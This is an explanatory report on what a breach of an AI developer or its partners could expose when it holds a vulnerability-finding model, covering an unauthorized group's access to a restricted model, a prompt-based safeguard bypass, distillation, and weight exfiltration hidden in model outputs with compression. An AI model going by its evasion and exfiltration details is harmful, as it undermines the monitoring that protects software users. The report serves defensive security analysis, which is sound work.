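# What a breach of an AI developer or its partner could expose when it holds a vulnerability-finding model

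## What does the holder of a vulnerability-finding model have that an intruder would want?

A vulnerability-finding model is an AI model that can find previously unknown security flaws in software. The strongest can also write code that exploits those flaws with little human help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced one called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. In September, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, classed its GPT-6 Astra as a higher cyber risk than any of its earlier models.

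Neither model is a specialist hacking tool. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that the model's skill came with general gains in programming, reasoning and working alone, and that Anthropic did not train it for this work. Both companies use their models, and give selected outsiders access to them, so that software makers can repair flaws before attackers find them. That work leaves the companies holding several things an attacker would want. Their value depends on what happens to a flaw between discovery and repair.

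### From flaw to installed update

One of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe had been in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, for 17 years. When another computer asks to connect, the part of FreeBSD that shares files over a network copies a piece of the request into a space in memory with room for 96 bytes, but it allows up to 400. A sender who supplies more than 96 bytes can therefore write over whatever lies beyond the space, including the record of which instruction the machine should run next.

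An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a flaw to make software do what its owner forbids. In this case it was a short series of network messages that gave the sender complete control of the server without a password. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit within several hours, without human help after the initial request. An outside security company had got an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

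A flaw is a zero-day until the software's maker has finished repairing it, and until then users have no fix to install. The repair, called a patch, can be tiny: for a flaw like FreeBSD's, the program has to compare the length of the incoming data with the space available. In coordinated disclosure, well-meaning finders tell the maker privately and publish only after a fix or a deadline. The usual deadline is 90 days, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's programme for sharing Mythos Preview with defenders. If a patch arrives sooner, finders commonly wait about another 45 days so that users have time to install it.

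They wait because the patch reveals the flaw. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program and work backwards from the changes to the mistake. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to attackers and its installation on users' machines. For years defenders could tolerate this gap because working backwards took scarce experts days or weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*).

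The same researchers then measured how much a model shortens that work. They gave Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for Firefox, whose makers patch quickly, with a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in the public source code and reaching users in a release. The model had its first working exploit in just under an hour, 18 days before the fix was released, and had eight after about 12 hours. These exploits ran against the browser's JavaScript engine on its own and were not yet attacks on the full browser. The researchers also gave the model 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code is secret. It built eight exploits that gave a user with few rights full control of the machine, for about $2,000 each.

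Some other software takes much longer to patch than Firefox. In November 2026, Anthropic described an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, the code that underlies most servers' start-up software, and said the fix could take months to reach machines in use (*Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware*, 2026).

### What the models can do now

By the time it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including flaws in every major operating system and browser. The larger change was in the model's ability to exploit flaws. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they were most worried by its ability to join partial exploits into a complete attack. Carlini and colleagues report that, given a set of known Firefox flaws and several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit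 twice, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, one of them 27 years old.

As of April, the model had found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had failed to turn any of them into a working remote exploit.

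OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classes a model as "Critical" if it develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such systems from start to finish, given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Astra meeting this threshold. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

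Part of the evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by human experts, it also built a full attack on a hardened browser and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

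Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from outside testing. Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest, "elite" class. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14%, 15% and 17%, and also no elite challenges. These results are compatible with the Critical label, which requires success against many systems, not all. On these figures, an intruder with full use of Astra would more likely than not fail to break one particular hard target, but would do very well if any of a hundred targets would suffice.

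The strongest public demonstration so far came from an unreleased research model that nobody outside Anthropic can use. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published in October, describes five exploit chains that the model built in the laboratory. An exploit chain gets through several layers of defence or reaches a critical result by combining steps. The table follows the summary in The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026).

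| Target | Effect | What the attacker needs | Fix (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs the attacker's code on the computer, outside the browser | The victim opens a web page | 20 October |
| Safari | Reads data from other sites where the victim is logged in | The victim opens a web page | 29 June |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | The phone in hand and a USB connection | Fixed, by Anthropic's account |
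| Windows | Crashes a server and keeps it down | A server that answers HTTP/3 web requests | April |
| Linux | Gives full control of a server with no login | A server that accepts multipath TCP connections | 15 October |

Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes, which confirms that the flaws are real. It is less clear how much of each chain the model built alone. As The Hacker News points out, Anthropic describes initial prompting and little human involvement but does not break down what people did at each step. Even allowing for that uncertainty, the Linux entry is the kind of remote attack that Mythos Preview had failed to produce in April.

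The dates in the last column also matter, because Anthropic reported the flaws to the software makers first and published a week after the Chrome fix. Until 20 October, anyone who read the right files at Anthropic would have had the material to build an attack on any Mac running ordinary Chrome.

Related models have reached customers. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) covers the November 2026 version, which Anthropic rates as better at finding flaws than its predecessors.

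### How an outsider reaches the model

Customers almost never hold a copy of the model. They use it through the developer's API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each customer opens an account and receives a key, a long secret string of characters, which the customer's software sends over the internet along with its text. Machines belonging to the developer, or to a cloud company that hosts the model, check the key, run the text through the model and return the answer. The model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on those machines.

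So if the developer checks only the key, anyone who copies it can pass as the customer. But every request passes through equipment that the developer or its host controls, where the developer can screen and record it and cut off the account. Many of the safeguards also operate there. These safeguards are the model's training to refuse harmful requests, the classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and the monitoring of accounts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when the company first opened a Mythos-class model to everyone in June, requests on some risky topics went to a weaker model instead.

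The way a developer deploys the model determines how many people hold access keys and what those keys let them do. In private deployment, only the developer uses the model, as with the research model behind the October chains. In restricted deployment, selected outside organisations or verified individuals also use it, often with some safeguards removed. These organisations are the developer's partners, and they include software makers, banks and security testers. In general release, any customer can use the model, with safeguards on.

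A single model can be in restricted deployment and general release at once. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but anyone may use Fable, while Mythos is for approved organisations. Since October, organisations have applied for Mythos under a scheme with three tiers of access, which Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. OpenAI made a similar split. It put Astra on general release on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026), but planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

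Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models states that even the general version, Fable 5.1, will look for flaws in source code for any user. The vetting for the other version therefore probably restricts access to the later steps, above all writing exploits.

### Five things to steal

Use of the running model is the most exposed asset, because an intruder can get it through any employee, partner or customer account that has access to the model. Once somebody notices the theft, the developer can end it by cancelling the key, but the intruder keeps whatever the model has already produced. The harm falls mostly on users of the software that the intruder chose to examine. The account's owner may also face a bill. Xiao and colleagues used $15,700 of API credit to obtain their eight Windows exploits.

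The weights are files on the machines that train and run the model, at the developer and any cloud company that hosts it. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and it would run without the classifiers and account monitoring on the developer's servers. A thief with enough computing power could therefore use it unmonitored against anyone's software for as long as it remained useful. OpenAI included stronger weight protections and encryption in the controls it announced in August, when it could not yet rule out that Astra was Critical.

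A developer that scans the world's software also builds up a findings store, which holds its records of unfixed flaws along with reports, test cases and sometimes finished exploits. To prove that such exploits exist, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of documents they held. The fingerprints reveal nothing now but will let readers confirm later that the documents existed in April. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports a store of over 29,000 candidate flaws by October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The outside security firms that check the findings and the software makers who receive the reports also hold parts of the store. A leak can't be undone, but the stolen findings become less useful to the thief as users install fixes. Until then, the leak endangers everyone who runs the affected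 programs, most of whom have no way of knowing.

The tools and instructions that turn a general model into an efficient scanner are often called a harness, and people disagree about their value. A researcher writing for APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, argues that much of the ability to find flaws lies in the harness, and reports reproducing frontier models' discoveries with ordinary commercial models. Anthropic's researchers have publicly described their own basic harness, which is modest. It consists of a sealed-off computer holding the program, a one-paragraph request, a ranking of files by how likely they are to contain flaws, and a second run of the model to discard trivial results.

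The Firefox tests suggest that the argument holds better for finding flaws than for exploiting them. In the same harness, Mythos Preview built eight exploits and Opus 4.8, the next best model, built two. The developer keeps these tools in its code repositories, partners also have them, and Anthropic has offered a set of them to qualifying customers. A theft could not be undone, but it would give the thief less than stealing the model or the findings would. The harm would again fall on users of whatever software the thief scanned.

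Credentials, source code and internal messages are worth stealing mainly because they help an intruder reach the other assets. They are kept on employees' laptops, in code repositories and chat systems, and with contractors. A company can replace a stolen password or key in a day, but an intruder who has learned the layout of its systems or the name of the person who manages the weights keeps that knowledge. At first the theft harms only the developer. It harms others too if a password opens an account with safeguards removed, or if a chat thread mentions an unfixed flaw in a named product, which is the same kind of information the findings store holds.

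## What does an intruder gain from stolen access to the running model?

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The channel's members look for information about unreleased models. The users say they did nothing harmful with this one. They got in partly by using data that criminals had stolen from another company. Before they gained access, a mistake at Anthropic had already made the model's existence public.

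### Two leaks before the launch

In late March, about two weeks before the announcement, a blog post leaked in which Anthropic described Mythos as "a step change" in performance. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the leak to human error and a misconfigured content management system, the software a company uses to prepare its web pages. Fortune broke the story after details of the model turned up in a publicly accessible database (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

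This leak didn't let anyone use the model, but people who collect unreleased models learned from it that there was one worth looking for. It is unclear whether the leak helped the Discord group, because the group had its own methods. These included bots that searched GitHub, a site where programmers store code, for details that AI companies had left exposed.

The other leak was at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to give feedback on AI models and works for several developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the theft to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. A group known as TeamPCP compromised the tool, and a second group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to get into Mercor, which it had chosen as a target. The thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Much of the concern was about the personal details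 of Mercor's recruits, some of whom have sued. But Mercor also handled data from AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

Only a tiny part of the stolen data was useful to the Discord group. It revealed the format Anthropic used for the online locations of its models, so someone who knew where the older models were could guess where a new one would be. A correct guess would have been useless without permission to use Anthropic's systems, which one member of the group had.

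### How the Discord group got in

Bloomberg's source was that member. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces part of the report, in which the person describes doing contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models. The work came with permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software, which the group combined with its guess about the location. The person added that the group could also use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models", which suggests that the weakness was not specific to Mythos Preview.

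Other outlets describe the entry differently. The Next Web reports that the group guessed a web address, while The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* emphasizes the contractor's login. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, who is not involved in the case, told Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, that the users reportedly got in by "just changing a model name". These three accounts probably describe the same event. A request to a hosted model includes a key and the model's name or address, so someone with a valid key who supplies the right name may get an answer. If that is what happened, Anthropic's or the vendor's system checked that the caller was an approved evaluator but not whether the approval covered this model. Tom's Hardware reports that the worker breached a protected environment and then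 let colleagues in, but the passage from Bloomberg describes no such barrier.

The date of the access is better established. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* gives it as 7 April, the day of the announcement, as does a passage from The Verge quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic's Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026). *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) dates the access to February but also to the day of the model's debut, so February appears to be a mistake. *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model* (Doyle, 2026) says the group made many attempts after the debut before it succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with access on the first day. Bloomberg had the best evidence of these outlets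 because the source supplied screenshots and demonstrated the model live.

A demonstration proves little beyond access. The public has only the member's word that nobody in the group ran security-related requests. The member said the group preferred tasks such as building simple websites, partly so that Anthropic would not notice. Anthropic could check the member's claims against its own records of what the account sent.

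Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through the systems of one of its outside vendors. It had no evidence that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. The investigation was still open on 22 April, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026), and its outcome is unclear. Quiroz-Gutierrez, relying on Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access. But AI Pulse's *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (2026), a brief June summary of an article in The Verge, says the group had access for two weeks before it was cut off. Bloomberg published its report two weeks after 7 April, which would fit Anthropic cutting off access once journalists asked about it. If so, its monitoring had missed two weeks of unauthorized use.

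### What makes stolen access valuable

The Discord group used its access to build some websites, which an ordinary model could also have built. A hostile intruder could have gained far more from the same access in less than two weeks. Mythos Preview built its eight Firefox exploits for Xiao and colleagues in about 12 hours, so a developer that notices a theft the next morning may be too late to prevent the worst of the harm.

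An intruder's most valuable requests are also the most conspicuous. Sudden requests for browser exploits from a contractor's account should attract attention. The Discord members built websites instead to avoid that attention. An intruder who takes over the account of a security tester or a large software maker can hide much more easily, because that account normally sends requests to find and exploit flaws.

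Spreading use across many accounts also makes it harder to detect. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Countering misuse of AI*, describes Chinese AI companies using Claude through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. It detected this traffic only after a huge amount had gone through. These campaigns targeted models on general release, where false customers can hide among real ones. A restricted model has fewer users, so the two weeks of undetected Discord use are more worrying than the Alibaba traffic, even though the volume was trivial.

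Safeguards matter at least as much as time. The same report says that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, wanted to harvest the hacking skills of a leading American model and began with Anthropic's Fable. Fable's safeguards spoiled so many of the results that Zhipu gave up and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's top model, because Zhipu's staff judged that company's safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic has an interest in telling this story, but one would expect a company in Zhipu's position to switch to models that gave it more usable results.

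Stolen access still has some value when the model has safeguards, because the intruder may be able to bypass them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June, researchers at Amazon used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks from Fable 5 that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that this bypass was narrow. An intruder with stolen access to a restricted version does not need a bypass if the developer has already removed the relevant safeguards for the account's owner. It is not known which safeguards applied to the account that the Discord group used.

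The intruder also has to choose a target. The code of widely used open-source software is public, so the intruder can download it and give it to the model. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* mentions that the model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. To attack a particular company, the intruder needs a way to reach its network, and the developer's records will then contain the victim's name. The model can help with this kind of attack too. Jungco reports that in testing it completed a simulated 32-step intrusion, which would take human professionals days, in several attempts.

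A thief may need more skill than the demonstrations suggest. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares Anthropic's published successes to a highlight reel. Security contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 reports, but Anthropic had not said how often the unfiltered model raised false alarms. Independent researchers have found that similar models also report convincing flaws in code that is already correct. An amateur with a thousand reports, most of them wrong, would have to work out which were real. False alarms are less of a problem when exploiting flaws, because a thief can test an exploit by running it on a spare machine.

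### An illustration: four days and $20,000

Suppose an intruder has a partner's key for four days and spends $20,000 of the partner's credit before anyone stops the intruder. Both numbers are invented and only illustrate scale.

Xiao and colleagues paid roughly $2,000 for each Windows exploit, so about $20,000 would get the intruder ten. Only eight of the 21 security fixes the researchers tried yielded an exploit, so at that rate the intruder would need about 26 fixes. Time should not be the limit, because the runs can happen in parallel.

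Exploits of this kind are useful only to someone who already has limited access to a machine, and they fail wherever the owner has installed Microsoft's fix. Ten of them would be valuable to a criminal gang that already has access to many poorly maintained networks, but only modestly useful to anyone else.

The intruder could instead spend the same money looking for unknown flaws. It would cover a search like Anthropic's scan of OpenBSD, which produced several dozen finds. These flaws stay useful for longer because no fix exists, but many would be minor, and the intruder would have to pay again to turn the good ones into exploits.

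The number of exploits an intruder can get depends heavily on which account is stolen. If a spending limit stops the intruder at $2,000, the yield is about one Windows exploit. A partner that scans its own products every day might overlook an extra $50,000, enough for 25. The thief pays none of this, so the price matters mainly because somebody may notice the bill. These figures assume that safeguards do not interfere and that the thief can run the model as well as the researchers did, so an estimate of ten exploits is probably too high for most thieves.

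### What cancelling a key does and does not end

Cancelling the key ends the intruder's use of the model at once. A developer can also cut off access for everyone. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including some of its own employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. Anthropic then switched both models off for every user in the world.

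An intruder whose stolen key is cancelled can regain access by getting another. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. A stolen key to a restricted model is harder for an intruder to replace, because the new one has to come from another approved user.

Any exploit the thief has already saved will keep working against a machine until the machine's owner installs a fix. If the exploit uses a zero-day that only the thief knows about, nobody has started on a fix. If the developer kept records of the stolen session, it can read them to see which flaws the model found and report those flaws to the software makers. To do this, it must distinguish the thief's requests from those of the account's real owner.

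The thief may also keep the model's answers and use them to train another model, which then picks up some of the original's abilities. This is called distillation. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous work, including cyberattacks, even when the copied exchanges contain little about the subject, and that the original's safeguards do not carry over. But distillation at this level takes many exchanges. Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts and put 770,609 exchanges through one part of its operation in ten days. A few people sharing a contractor's login could hardly do that unnoticed, so the lasting loss from a small theft is the software flaws the model finds for them.

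### Did China already have access?

After the Discord case, David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get hold of Mythos, "it's already been breached by China." He reasoned that thousands of people at the 40 or so companies in the programme probably had access, so a leak was bound to happen. Daring Fireball made the same argument about Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies.

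Lindner inferred this from how easy the entry had been and offered no direct evidence. Entry was also harder than "random" suggests, because one member of the group had valid permission. A foreign agency would have needed an insider or a stolen login. Agencies are good at obtaining both, and anyone with the Mercor data could have made the same guess about the model's location. These are good reasons to think the risk was serious, but they do not establish that an agency gained access.

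In June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing one unnamed person, that the government had imposed the export controls partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group this was, how it got in or how the White House knew. Nolan describes the same report differently, saying the group was suspected of using the bypass Amazon found. That would be misuse of Fable 5, which was then on general release, and would not be evidence about whether anyone stole access to Mythos Preview in April. David Sacks, a White House adviser, publicly gave the bypass as the reason for the controls. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations with the company.

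People in China used Fable 5 even though Anthropic prohibits use of its products there. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes Chinese social media filling with first impressions of the model in early June. But these users were enthusiasts and startups trying a new product, and the model had its safeguards on.

Anthropic's September report slightly weakens Lindner's claim as it applies to companies. The distillation campaigns it attributes to Chinese developers targeted Anthropic's Opus models, and a company with secret access to an unrestricted Mythos would have had little reason to struggle with Fable's safeguards, as Zhipu did. But the report covers only what Anthropic detected. An intelligence agency would be more careful than Zhipu and would not need to share its access with a commercial laboratory. Chinese access to Mythos Preview is therefore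 plausible, and perhaps more than plausible for state agencies, but the only published evidence is one anonymous account of a suspicion.

Grey-market offers of Mythos access would not settle the question either, because the sellers may be supplying a different model. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany audited 17 services that resell access to Western models and found that many substitute cheaper ones, Tom's Hardware reports. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the real one scored nearly 84%.

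## What would theft of the weights add, and how hard is it?

Cancelling a key stops a thief only because the model runs on machines that the developer or its host controls. A thief who has copied the weights can run the model elsewhere. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user in June, anyone with stolen weights could have kept using the models.

The developer would also have no records of how the stolen copy is used, so it could not warn software makers about the flaws the copy finds, and they may first learn of a flaw when attackers exploit it.

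Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with the weights, and a thief can remove it with a modest amount of further training. The thief can also specialise the model the same way, for example by training it on exploits that worked. The files can be copied without limit, so one theft could supply several groups.

### What the thief still needs

The individual numbers that make up a model's weights are called parameters. The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by 8. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each therefore takes up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes.

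To run the model at a useful speed, the thief has to hold all of it in the memory of specialised chips. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) tested a defence for models in use on graphics processors with 46 gigabytes of memory each, and it would take 44 of those just to hold this model. A well-funded criminal group could rent that many. Large-scale scanning needs more, because the thief has to run many attempts in parallel to get results quickly. Computing power therefore limits how much software a thief can examine in a week, but it would not prevent a patient thief from working through one important program.

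The thief also needs software to run the model. Free packages can run many published models, but a frontier model may have an unusual design, and the thief would then need some of the developer's own code. Scanning tools would be easier to replicate, since Anthropic's researchers have publicly described their basic harness. OpenAI's description of Astra's hacking ability includes the condition "with the right tools and access", and stolen weights do not give the thief access to a victim's network.

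Skilled staff are probably the hardest thing for a small group to acquire, because it needs people who can keep the machines running and separate real flaws from convincing false alarms. Intelligence agencies and rival AI companies already employ such people. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview would probably have had more trouble using the weights than using the contractor's login, which gave it a working model at Anthropic's expense.

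### No confirmed theft so far

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light in the year since. The Discord group used a model that stayed on its usual servers. The large campaigns by Chinese companies collected answers from Claude and the models behind ChatGPT rather than the weights.

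This record is only mildly reassuring, because a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, and a developer that didn't notice the theft couldn't report it. The absence of known cases is better evidence that criminals haven't stolen one, since they tend to sell or publish what they steal.

### How long it takes to copy a model out

The time needed to steal weights over a network is their size divided by the rate at which a thief can send data out unnoticed. The hypothetical 2-terabyte model would take 20 days at 100 gigabytes a day, or 200 days at 10 gigabytes a day. Nobody can calculate this time for Mythos or Astra from public information, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the models' sizes. The rate that would go unnoticed is even less certain, since it depends on how closely the developer watches its traffic. The calculation doesn't apply to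 an insider with physical access, who could carry out 2 terabytes on a pocket-sized drive.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, analysed theft over a network of a model they assumed to be about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters and 3.6 terabytes of weights. Their attacker has already broken into a server that runs the model and can read the unencrypted weights. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the weights inside the model's ordinary answers and collect them through fake customer accounts. The paper assumes that the attacker has up to 200,000 such accounts among 100 million daily users, and that hidden data can make up a tenth of each answer.

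If every account receives ten pages of text a day, those figures give 0.6 gigabytes of stolen data a day, and the theft takes more than 16 years. If every account also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size would cut the first time to about six months and the second to under four days.

The paper also assumes that the defender has a fixed 0.1% chance of noticing the attack each day. The chance of finishing unnoticed is then 0.999 raised to the number of days the theft takes. For the 118-day theft this is 89%, so compression hardly matters. If the daily chance of detection were 5% instead, the 118-day theft would almost always fail, while the compressed one would still succeed about 83% of the time. Compression is therefore most useful against a developer with fairly good monitoring.

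A restricted model has much less traffic in which this kind of thief could hide the weights. With 1,000 accounts receiving ten pages a day each, even stealing compressed weights would take about a century. But models that work as agents can produce far more text than a chatbot, and at a thousand pages a day per account, the theft would take about a year. Some restricted models also share their weights with a public model, as Mythos 5.2 does with Fable 5.2. If the same servers run both, Fable's public traffic could hide the theft of the shared weights.

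### How far the weights can shrink

Developers already compress models so that they cost less to run, and Brown and colleagues note that many models in service use 8 or even 4 bits per parameter instead of 16. Compression for theft can go further, because the compressed version doesn't have to work as long as the thief can repair the model afterwards with some extra training. The researchers replaced small groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, stored corrections for the resulting errors, and retrained the model after decompressing it.

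The compression tests used two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores below come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. The sizes and times are for the hypothetical trillion-parameter model with the same compression.

| Bits per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters | Days at 100 GB a day | Test model's exam score, before and after |
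|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 20 | No compression |
| 3.01 | 376 GB | 3.8 | Qwen2-7B: 70.5 to 65.5 |
| 2.26 | 283 GB | 2.8 | Qwen2-7B: 70.5 to 61.2 |
| 1.52 | 190 GB | 1.9 | Qwen2-7B: 70.5 to 48.5 |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 1.4 | Qwen2-1.5B: 56.5 to 54.9 |
| 0.58 | 73 GB | 0.7 | Qwen2-1.5B: 56.5 to 48.4 |

In the paper's headline result, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The larger model did much worse at a similar setting, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. Some of that difference may come from the repair stage, in which the researchers retrained the smaller model on a billion tokens (pieces of words) and the larger one on only 50 million. A thief with a valuable model would presumably spend more on retraining.

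The paper also suggests that compression of 100-fold or more may be possible, since larger models seem easier to compress. At 160-fold, an attacker could copy out the trillion-parameter model in three hours. The evidence for such high compression is a test on Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. The researchers measured how much the compressed numbers differed from the originals, but did not check whether the model could still answer questions.

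Nobody tested whether a compressed model could still write an exploit, either. An exam of separate questions probably understates the damage from compression, because building an exploit takes a long series of steps and one mistake can ruin it. A thief who wanted Mythos for its hacking ability might not risk compressing it below 3 bits, and at that level an existing compression method did as well as the new one. Compressing the hypothetical model to 3 bits would cut the time needed from 20 days to about four. If the server already stores the model at 4 bits, the thief starts with 500 gigabytes, and compression to 3 bits saves little more than a day.

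The thief must also compress the weights on the developer's machines before sending them out. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this work could be noticeable and that their model leaves it out.

### Protections for the weights

The simplest defence is to limit outbound data. Halving the permitted rate doubles the time a thief needs to copy the weights, even if they are compressed. The limit can't go below what customers use, so Brown and colleagues suggest putting the systems that make images and speech on separate machines. Only text then has to leave the servers holding the main model. By their figures, a user who gets one image a day receives about 50 times as much data as a user who gets only text. These limits don't prevent someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive.

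OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Someone who copies a checkpoint from storage or steals the disk can't use the weights without the key. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls that server can wait until it does. The attack that Brown and colleagues describe begins at this point.

Confidential computing tries to protect the weights while the model is running. The hardware creates a sealed area that even the cloud company's software can't enter, and it encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the graphics processors. According to Jain and colleagues, the weights are still unencrypted in the graphics processors' memory, where access rules protect them, so someone who can probe the hardware directly may be able to read them. The protection also fails if any machine involved lacks it. Jain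 and colleagues write that it adds a delay of 10% to 20% and that most models in service run without it.

Their own system, CloakLM, makes the contents of a server's graphics memory harder to interpret for an intruder who can read it without breaking into the server, for instance from another customer's machine in the same data centre. Such an intruder can normally rebuild the model, because standard software stores the weights in long unbroken stretches and in a predictable order. CloakLM shuffles the layers, scatters their pieces around the memory and moves them again at intervals. It also slows copying by filling spare capacity on the connection to the graphics processor with dummy traffic.

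Without CloakLM, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a copy of the memory in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time, and the model ran at practically the same speed. The tests covered models of 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. Jain and colleagues say that CloakLM does not protect against an intruder who has taken over the server itself, because the server holds the locations of all the pieces. It therefore helps against a dishonest neighbour or technician in a rented data centre, but not against the attacker in the compression paper.

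A secure weight module, a specialised, tamper-resistant device that holds the weights, might stop that attacker too, because breaking into the surrounding computer would not be enough to copy them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the module as something still to "design and build". The paper draws on interviews and surveys of more than 20 leaders and experts in AI and security, who ranked the module eighth in importance among possible projects and confidential computing fourth. Even a perfect module would have to let the model answer questions, so it would not prevent a thief with a stolen key from using the model or training another model on its answers.

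Brown and colleagues tested two defences that change the weights themselves. The first, training a model to be harder to compress, made the compressed file only 3% to 10% larger, which would add a few hours to a four-day theft. The second keeps altering the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model looked much harder.

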